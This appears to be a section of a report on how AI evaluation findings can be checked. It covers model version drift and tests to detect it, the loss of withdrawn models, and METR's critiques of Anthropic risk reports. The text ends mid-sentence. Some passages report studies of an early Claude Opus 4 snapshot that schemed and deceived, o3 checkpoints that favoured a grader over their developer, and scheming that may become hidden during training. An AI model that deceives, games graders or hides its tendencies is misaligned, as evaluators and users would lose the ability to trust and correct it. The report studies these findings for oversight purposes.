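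*The Leaderboard Illusion* has thirteen authors. Eight of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of Cohere's experience there. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and they support the argument about selection with simulations and an experiment in which they submitted private versions themselves. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many private versions each developer can test at once, for example to three.

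The same problem can arise in a confidential evaluation if a developer gives an evaluator four checkpoints and the report covers only one. Readers need to know how many there were and who chose the one reported. Pooling many attempts raises a score in a similar way, so a single run should not be expected to match a pooled result. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pools 127 runs of various models, which together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once.

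### Findings about models the public never gets

Some of the most serious findings concern checkpoints that developers never release. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model. Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the snapshot's extreme willingness to follow its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and said it had mitigated this problem before release.

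If someone ran Apollo's scenarios on the released Opus 4 and found little deception, it could mean that Anthropic's changes worked, that Apollo overestimated the problem, or that the released model is better at recognising the scenarios as tests. The result would be useful to customers but couldn't settle whether Apollo's warning was right. Checking the warning would require the early snapshot, or at least the transcripts. Ideally, a tester would run both versions with the same prompts and harness, which would also show how much Anthropic's changes had achieved. However, if the released model still deceived as often as the snapshot, the repeat would be strong evidence that Anthropic had not fixed the problem.

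The o3 checkpoints behind Apollo's July 2026 results have even less of a public counterpart. According to MINT Research, they came from a training run that was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. Apollo trained them further on artificial documents, then tested whether they would follow the developer's preferences or those of the grader that scores a model's answers. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader 87% of the time and an earlier one 40%.

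It doesn't take many runs to distinguish a gap that large from chance. If the figures came from 13 of 15 runs and 6 of 15 runs, z would be about 2.7, although the formula is only approximate for such small numbers. The result also doesn't depend on a comparison with the released o3, since both checkpoints come from the same training run. But it concerns one scenario, and only someone with access to the checkpoints can repeat it. Testing the released o3 could show whether it favours graders over its developer, but not whether that tendency grew during this training run, because the released model also had other training.

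Earlier that month, Apollo had argued for outside assessments of whole training runs. It expects signs of scheming to increase partway through training and then become hard to see before the final checkpoint, either because the model has learned to hide them or because training has removed only the visible part. The o3 result supports the claim that such a tendency can grow during training. It doesn't show that the tendency later becomes hard to see, because the run included none of the safety training that might have hidden it.

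Apollo stands to gain from the proposal because it hopes to carry out these assessments itself, but the easiest version would not give it much control. Developers could run a fixed set of Apollo's tests on their own intermediate checkpoints while training continues, without delaying a release. They could also start with an outdated training run, which would contain fewer valuable secrets. If they saved the checkpoints, a later examiner could repeat the tests on the models Apollo's findings are about.

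## Detecting changes in a model that is still served

A test of a released model describes it only as it was on the day of the test, because the company may update it later. OpenAI suggested such an update as the reason its two SimpleQA scores for o3 differed. Version drift is a change in a served model's behaviour while its public name stays the same. If a second tester gets a different score six months after the first, drift may explain the difference even if neither tester made a mistake.

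### How a model can change under the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the parts of a service that a provider can change without telling anyone. The provider can replace the weights. DeepSeek, for example, has served several successive models under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. A provider can also compress the weights by storing each number with fewer digits, which saves money and may slightly alter the answers. Or it can keep the same weights and change the software around them: the hidden instructions, the filters that block requests, the limit on reasoning, or the router that decides which model or server handles each request.

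Some of these changes are unintended. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that xAI's Grok ran on altered hidden instructions three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates. That year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Researchers usually guard against model changes by requesting a dated snapshot. An alias such as "gpt-5" points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, whereas a snapshot name should always refer to the same version. All nine API providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that users could pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. None published enough information for an outsider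 to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the provider's safety report.

A pinned snapshot can behave differently later, even though Anthropic states that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents such a change under a fixed Claude 4.6 name and concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". In June the model used its optional reasoning in 59% of repeated runs, but when the researchers later tried to restore the same set-up, it used reasoning in every run. One component of the bias they were measuring halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same.

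### Why identical requests get different answers

Two requests can also produce different answers when nothing has changed. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually draws one at random, favouring high scores. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and one scores a full point more than the other. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the leader 73% of the time. At 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

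Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation in a model's answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The scores for each token therefore vary slightly, and if two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen and alter the rest of the answer. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, note that even the closed-model APIs with some control over sampling don't offer fully repeatable output. A tester therefore has to compare many answers from each date, because a single changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed.

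### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the founding study of such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions at a temperature of 0.1. In the best-known task, the models had to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* presented this result as a complete reversal.

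Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". Neither version usually carried out the divisions it listed. Because the original test used only primes, a change in how the model guessed had looked like a sharp drop in mathematical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the coding test, in which Chen and colleagues checked only whether the whole output would run. The June GPT-4 added text around its code, which made the output fail even if the code was correct.

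Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 did about as well as a program that always answers "composite". The March version did much better than Narayanan and Kapoor's result suggested, probably because the new composites were easier. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, but more than nine in ten composites in the tested range have such a factor, and many of those are even.

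Another task in the revised paper supports the distinction between behaviour and ability. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval, meaning those that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. When GPT-4 was told to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The June version had largely stopped following that instruction, and its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March one, at 32% against 27%.

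Narayanan and Kapoor were right about ability, but they accepted that this did little to help users whose software had stopped working. The distinction also matters for safety findings, since a dangerous ability reported in March may remain in June even if the original prompt no longer brings it out.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different dates in their names, so they showed how much an update can change a model but didn't show that a snapshot had changed while keeping the same name.

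### Changes found since 2023

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) compares how ChatGPT-5 handled conversations with a simulated user who was becoming delusional, using results from two dates in 2025. In mid-August, the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In early October, under the same API name, that ratio was roughly reversed. The August results came from another team's benchmark, so a difference in method could have contributed to the change. But GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, which makes that explanation less likely.

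*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated a test of bias over 13 months with 248,400 API calls. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models in the first round, only one was still available under its old name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths of its original size. An old finding may therefore still be right about the direction of an effect when its numbers are out of date.

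The broadest survey is by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, who checked 189 API endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, but found at least one in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. Of the four providers they asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

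### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a standard statistical one. A tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as one API on two dates, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test has four steps:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from each source. Gao and colleagues typically used 25 prompts and ten answers to each, so 250 answers per source.
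2. Measure how similar any two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues' best measure counts the positions at which both answers have the same token or character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance is known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

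Suppose two answers from July match at 20% of positions on average, two from December match at 23%, and one from each month match at 20%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.03. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. A distance of 0.03 can be serious. Gao and colleagues measured about that much between Meta's Llama-3 8B and the version Perplexity served, and also between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

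For the last step, the tester can use a permutation test. A program mixes the July and December answers, deals them at random into two new sets of the original size and calculates the distance again. It does this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1.2%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester can reject the hypothesis that nothing changed.

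In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test, using ten answers per prompt, detected a median of 77.4% of the changes. It was much worse at detecting weights stored with 16 bits per number instead of 32. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

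A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass doesn't certify that the provider is serving the right model. It shows only that the test found no difference on the prompts used. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a more sensitive test whose queries are harder for a provider to recognise, but the tester must run an authentic copy of the model locally, which outsiders checking a closed model can't do.

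### Cheaper tests for frequent use

**Token probabilities.** Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They average each token's log probability over several requests, then use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. To measure sensitivity, they made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. Their method ranked a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing and 50% for guessing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with model equality testing.

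The main limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. The method can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, and a provider that recognised the query could send a stored reply.

**Nearly tied prompts.** Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect changes using only the model's text output. They look for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature of 0.01, an update that moves one of those scores by 0.1 turns an even split into near certainty, while a token that leads by a full point is chosen almost every time before and after the update. To find ties, they try random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then check each prompt three times a day.

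One prompt is not enough, because if a model is evenly split between two answers, three responses will agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. The method ranked changed models above unchanged ones about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had announced one of them, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

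Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found usable prompts on up to 78% of 131 endpoints, but they had left out expensive models. The method fails where the API hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. It would probably also have missed Anthropic's 2025 fault, because even at the worst point only two or three of 15 requests would have reached a faulty server.

**Simple choices.** Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so these frequencies form a fingerprint. They collect 1,000 reference answers to each of five questions, then 50 more per question for each audit. They designed the method to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, and tested it on 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5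 and GPT-6 Sol. When they tested four of the models more closely, its decisions were correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

An evaluator's reference could be an earlier fingerprint of the same API. But Miao and colleagues tested cases where one model replaced another, which is easier to detect than a small update. They also found that a change in settings can trigger an alarm even when the model has not changed.

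| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text answers to about 25 prompts | Misses small updates |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them | Most APIs don't |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text, and prompts that produce ties | Hidden reasoning and faults that affect few requests |
| Simple choices | Text, and about 1,000 reference answers per question | Sensitivity to small updates unknown |

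All four methods have trouble detecting changes that affect only certain topics. A new filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not alter a model's reply to "x" or to a question about its favourite colour. According to Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT has a router that moves especially sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and outsiders can't test it at scale through the API. These may be the changes that matter most for findings about dangerous abilities, so the evaluator also has to ask questions on the dangerous topic.

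Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. The measured change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so an overall average would have missed it.

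### How many questions does it take?

A cheap detector can show that something changed but not whether the model got worse at the task in the original finding. For that, the evaluator has to repeat the task itself, with enough questions. If accuracy falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent questions needed on each date is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions on each date. A fall to 70% would require about 290, and a fall to 78% about 6,500. With 100 questions on each date, the evaluator would have about a 14% chance of detecting the fall to 75%.

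Using the same questions on both dates can reduce the number of questions needed, because the evaluator can ignore those whose result didn't change. If 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the net fall is again five points, but about 470 questions are enough. Reworded versions of a question aren't independent of each other. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions and treated each set of six as one unit in the statistics.

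These numbers are manageable for short questions but not for long agent tasks. At $50 an attempt, 1,090 tasks would cost $54,500 on each date, so it makes sense to run a cheap detector often and the full test rarely.

### A routine for evaluators

1. Pin a dated snapshot. If the provider offers only an alias, record which version it points to. Check the terms of service too, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had clauses that could discourage independent testing.
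2. For every run, log the date and time, provider, temperature and hidden instructions, along with the usual details of model, harness and budget. Keep the full answers as well as the scores.
3. On the day of the main test, collect two sets of answers to a fixed set of probe questions and compare them. Kaplan calls this a null test. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much variation to expect from an unchanged model.
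4. Include probes with different correct answers, so that a new habit of guessing doesn't look like a loss of skill. Add some on the topic of the original finding, and run them with reasoning on and off where possible.
5. Run a cheap detector daily or weekly, with a threshold chosen in advance. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year, so act only on large changes that persist.
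6. Repeat the full set of probes on a fixed schedule and after any lasting alarm. If an AI model scores the answers, have it score some of the old ones again. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search engines, warns that a provider can silently change the judge too. If the scores of the old answers have moved, the judge is a likely cause.
7. Report the dates with the result. If the probes show no change, state how large a change they could have missed.

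An evaluator with early access could start this log before the release. The fingerprint from five harmless questions would cost a few dollars at most, and comparing it with the public snapshot's fingerprint would give a first indication of whether the company released the model that the evaluator tested. A match would not prove that the weights were identical, because that would require hardware attestation of the model being run, and a mismatch could come from a new setting or filter. If the early answers will be confidential, the evaluator should ask before the test begins for permission to publish the comparison.

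## Working with findings on models that have been withdrawn

Testers can check a model for drift only while the company still serves it. Companies usually withdraw a model in two stages. The first is deprecation, when the company announces that it will withdraw the model, normally on a stated date, and the model keeps working until then. The second is shutdown, which Anthropic and Google call retirement, when outsiders can no longer query the model. OpenAI will shut down o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, so little time remains to repeat the 2025 tests of either model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June.

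### How much warning companies give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). In 2026, Google gave users of its main Gemini models between zero and about 15 weeks' notice. The table shows some recent cases. Its dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

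| Model | Announcement | Withdrawal | Notice | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | Fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

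OpenAI gave half the notice it promises for generally available models when it announced the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its list of shutdowns gives no reason. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

Google's redirects are more likely to mislead a checker than an error message is. Someone who repeats an old test under the name "gemini-2.5-pro" now gets a score from another model, and could mistake the difference for drift or for an error in the original finding. On Google's cloud service, however, requests for a retired model typically fail, according to Google Cloud. A tester should therefore read the provider's list of retirements on the day of the test.

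New users can lose access to a model before its official retirement date. Google Cloud blocks them a month before a model retires. In September 2026, Google also restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, although it had not yet deprecated the models. The team that made a finding could keep testing, but a second team that had never used the models could not run its own tests to check the finding.

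Providers withdraw settings as well as models. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its API in October 2026, so anyone repeating a temperature-zero test on an older Claude model has to use an earlier API version.

Companies withdraw models mainly because computing capacity is limited. Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. Low demand is another reason. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. OpenAI had removed it once before and restored it after complaints (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, so testing doesn't always have to stop when a model is reported as retired.

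### How many studies depend on withdrawn models

The largest count comes from *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, in which Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to list the models in 74,029 computational linguistics papers from 2018 to 2026. They then checked the closed models, whose weights are not public, against the retirement lists of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from these companies, 71.6% used at least one version that the company had deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that it had shut down. Many of these papers had lost only one of several models. In 1,348 papers, or about 7%, all the closed models from the three companies were gone.

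Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. For many of the others, Dong and colleagues had to work out the model's status from a family name such as "GPT-4".

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how soon models are retired after the publication of biomedical papers that mention them. They searched abstracts published since 2022 and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had retired by the time of publication or was due to retire within two years, including 2.9% where it had already retired when the paper was published. They excluded mentions that said only "ChatGPT", which can't be matched to a particular model. They extracted the names with a GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI will shut down in January 2027, so their own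 study may soon have the same problem.

The models' retirement dates also suggest that the 34.3% figure is now too low. Of the linguistics papers, 6,513 used GPT-4, which was due to shut down in October 2026, and 6,502 used GPT-4o, which will shut down in January.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits one of Sarkar's own studies, which tested whether models found the same structure in a prompt each time they read it. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the commercial host had withdrawn ten of the study's fifteen named models, including four of the eight in its main results. The models had public weights, so someone with enough computing power might still run them, though not in the host's original set-up. One host's withdrawals are weak evidence of the usual rate of loss, but they show how quickly a study can become impossible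 to repeat as described.

Withdrawn models are often not the biggest obstacle. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to supply the necessary code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues partly reproduced two of the five and could not reproduce the other three. Deprecated models caused problems in five of the 18, while missing files and conflicts between software versions affected six each. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as none of 85 papers reproduced, because most of the 85 were never tested.

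### Why confidential findings are worse off

When an academic tests a public model and publishes its answers, others can repeat the test until the model is withdrawn and read the saved answers afterwards. They often can't do either for a confidential finding on an unreleased checkpoint. The checkpoint never had a public interface, so the usual notice periods don't apply. METR's first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was replaced by a second after three days. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, the outputs of an unreleased version are also confidential, so the evaluator can't publish them in place of the missing model.

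Precautions against leaks can make findings on withdrawn models even harder to check. If the developer keeps no record of the API traffic in order to protect the test questions, the evaluator may hold the only transcripts. Losing them would rule out re-analysis too.

The closest public model can also be withdrawn. The released Claude Opus 4 was the obvious model for following up Apollo Research's warning about an early snapshot, but Anthropic's API no longer serves it. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed part of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a checker may still find the model there.

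### What a checker can still do

Shutting down a model doesn't weaken a finding that rests on an authentic transcript of the model succeeding at a task. Findings based on scores or comparisons are more vulnerable, and there are three main ways to check them.

Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, so much of the later audit could re-analyse these without new runs. Sarkar wrote that half the paper would be unfalsifiable without them. Of the seven claims and assumptions that Sarkar re-examined, only one remained strongly supported. For instance, two equally reasonable rules for combining repeated measurements gave different results for four of the eight models.

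The audit also showed the limits of saved records. An earlier version of the study had described models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. Sarkar later withdrew the claim, suspecting a fault in the study's own software, which cancelled any request that took longer than 60 seconds. The models had been retired by then, so Sarkar could not confirm the cause. Evaluators should therefore save failed requests, error messages and response times along with the answers. They should also keep their own copies, since a provider can withdraw its testing tools as well as its models. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026.

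**Testing an open-weight model alongside the closed one.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it remains usable as long as someone keeps a copy. An evaluator can give it the same tasks as the closed model, in the same harness, and publish both scores. Suppose the closed model scores 60% on 200 tasks and the open one scores 45%. Two years later, the closed model has been withdrawn and a second team runs the open one. If it scores about 45%, the team has probably rebuilt the test correctly. If it scores 30%, something in the set-up has probably changed, since chance would rarely cause a gap of more than about 10 points.

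Neither result tests the closed model directly, but a matching score makes it easier to trust comparisons between the old 60% and new results. This works only if the open model can do some of the tasks, because a model that fails them all will score zero in almost any harness. Michaelov and colleagues also advise researchers to store a copy of the weights where they can, since an open model can become unavailable, and to record the hardware and software, since a different set-up can change the model's answers.

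Outputs from an open model don't reveal the developer's secrets, so they are easier to publish after a confidential evaluation. The evaluator should still get permission in advance, because the contract may cover these outputs too.

Repeating the test on a successor model shows whether a problem persists, but not whether the old finding was right. A failure to reproduce the finding is at least as hard to interpret as it is with a released model. The recommended replacement may also be a poor match, as when Google sends requests for a Pro model to a Flash model.

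Even another version of the same model can give a very different result. Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce one paper that reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages. The paper didn't name the snapshot, so they used the June 2023 one. Over 15 runs, they estimated a range of about 46% to 55%. The model version or the software may explain the gap, but they could not separate the two.

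Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by running the old model and its successor side by side during the notice period. Suppose the old model scores 40% and the new one 55%. A later team that gets about 55% for the new model has probably matched the original set-up, and can compare its other results with the old 40%. The successor will also be retired eventually, so the comparison has to be repeated for each new model, and the errors accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 3 points, a chain of four independent comparisons has a standard error of 6 points.

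### Planning for the shutdown in advance

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that use AI models. Authors should name the exact snapshot and report four more items about any model they access through a company's service. The last column of the table adapts these items to a confidential evaluation.

| Item | What authors report | What a confidential evaluator could report |
|---|---|---|
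| Access | Provider, endpoint, region and API version; single requests or a chat; any memory, web search or tools | The same, if the contract allows it |
| Deprecation status | Whether the company still serves the model, any retirement date, and when the authors checked | Whether the developer has agreed to keep the checkpoint, and until when |
| Plan for replication after retirement | Raw outputs, an open-weight substitute with its score, or a statement that exact replication will be impossible | Who holds the outputs, who may read them, and the score of an open-weight model |
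| Usage and cost | Number of calls, tokens and approximate spending | The same |

The third item is the most useful because it makes authors think about the shutdown while they can still prepare for it. But authors can satisfy it by stating that nobody will be able to repeat their work exactly, which warns readers but doesn't make the finding easier to check. Dong and colleagues say reviewers should treat the items as reporting requirements, not as grounds for rejecting a paper, partly to protect researchers with small budgets. A government or company relying on a safety finding could reasonably ask for more.

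### What a promise to preserve weights is worth

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term. According to endoflife.date, a website that tracks when products lose support, the commitment covers publicly released models. Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again, but hasn't set a date.

The promise is valuable because an exact rerun is impossible once the last copy of the weights is gone. But an outside checker also needs access, and Anthropic decides who may query a retired model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown. That could help a well-funded checker, but no checker is entitled to it. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that assured lasting access to old versions. Access also doesn't depend entirely on the company. Dong and colleagues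 note that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, though it has since returned.

An evaluator also shouldn't assume that a promise about public models covers an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards. Many confidential findings are about these versions, which a developer may have little commercial reason to keep.

Restoring the right weights doesn't recreate the original service. If Anthropic brought a model back in 2028, the model might run behind new filters, and the API might reject settings used in the original test. Saved answers to fixed probe questions would help a checker spot such changes.

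For a confidential evaluation, a better promise would name the checkpoints the evaluator tested and commit the developer to keeping their configuration as well as their weights. It would also state how long the developer will keep them and who may request a rerun. The evaluator would have to preserve the harness, prompts and scoring rules for the same period, perhaps by depositing them with a neutral third party.

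## Disputing a finding

People can dispute a finding without rerunning the test. A reviewer who has seen the company's evidence can publish their disagreement, and outsiders can examine the model's output. When neither is enough, legislators, regulators and courts have some power to make a company disclose more.

### METR and the survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company's tests of autonomous work could no longer support this because Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

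METR saw the questionnaire and thought it was far too imprecise to support a claim of very low risk. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1%, but only the 1% estimates would support the claim.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic had contacted those five and decided that they had meant another threshold or had changed their minds. One of them had never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR also pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the survey. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure in this case, though it had seen only summaries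 of the conversations.

Another objection, which would have applied even to a perfect survey, was that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use, which had produced no credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It graded none of its objections "critical", but said it might have done so without the additional evidence, so the grades alone make Anthropic's written argument look stronger than METR thought it was.

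METR delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. One judged Anthropic's report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would mention the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, as METR expected. These corrections would settle two of METR's nine objections but leave the more serious ones, including those about the answer options and partial automation. METR recommended the original version to readers. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see which criticisms a company has dealt with. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the work was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

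### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The next dispute was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. In its August risk report, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa reports that the company acknowledged a considerable speedup, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

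That factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as having two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

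METR had read the private version of the August report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

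METR was right about the wording. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be about a 46% chance that the true factor was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but "not yet" still obscures how close the estimate was to two.

On 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. The disagreement became public late, almost 12 weeks after Anthropic published its report. METR's challenge also depended on unusually deep access. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another section of the same report in October, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version and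 called their review "relatively lightweight".

In the same week as METR's November review, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's work influenced that statement. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's estimate of a doubling is not enough to support that conclusion. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, but METR's comparison period included Anthropic's slow stretch, so the ratio under the policy could be well below two. On the other hand, the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. So two people who accept all of METR's figures can still disagree about the threshold.

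Cotra also tested whether the doubling fits the other public figures. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute supplies a share s of the old rate of progress and keeps growing as before, the overall rate can double only if methods improve x times as fast, where

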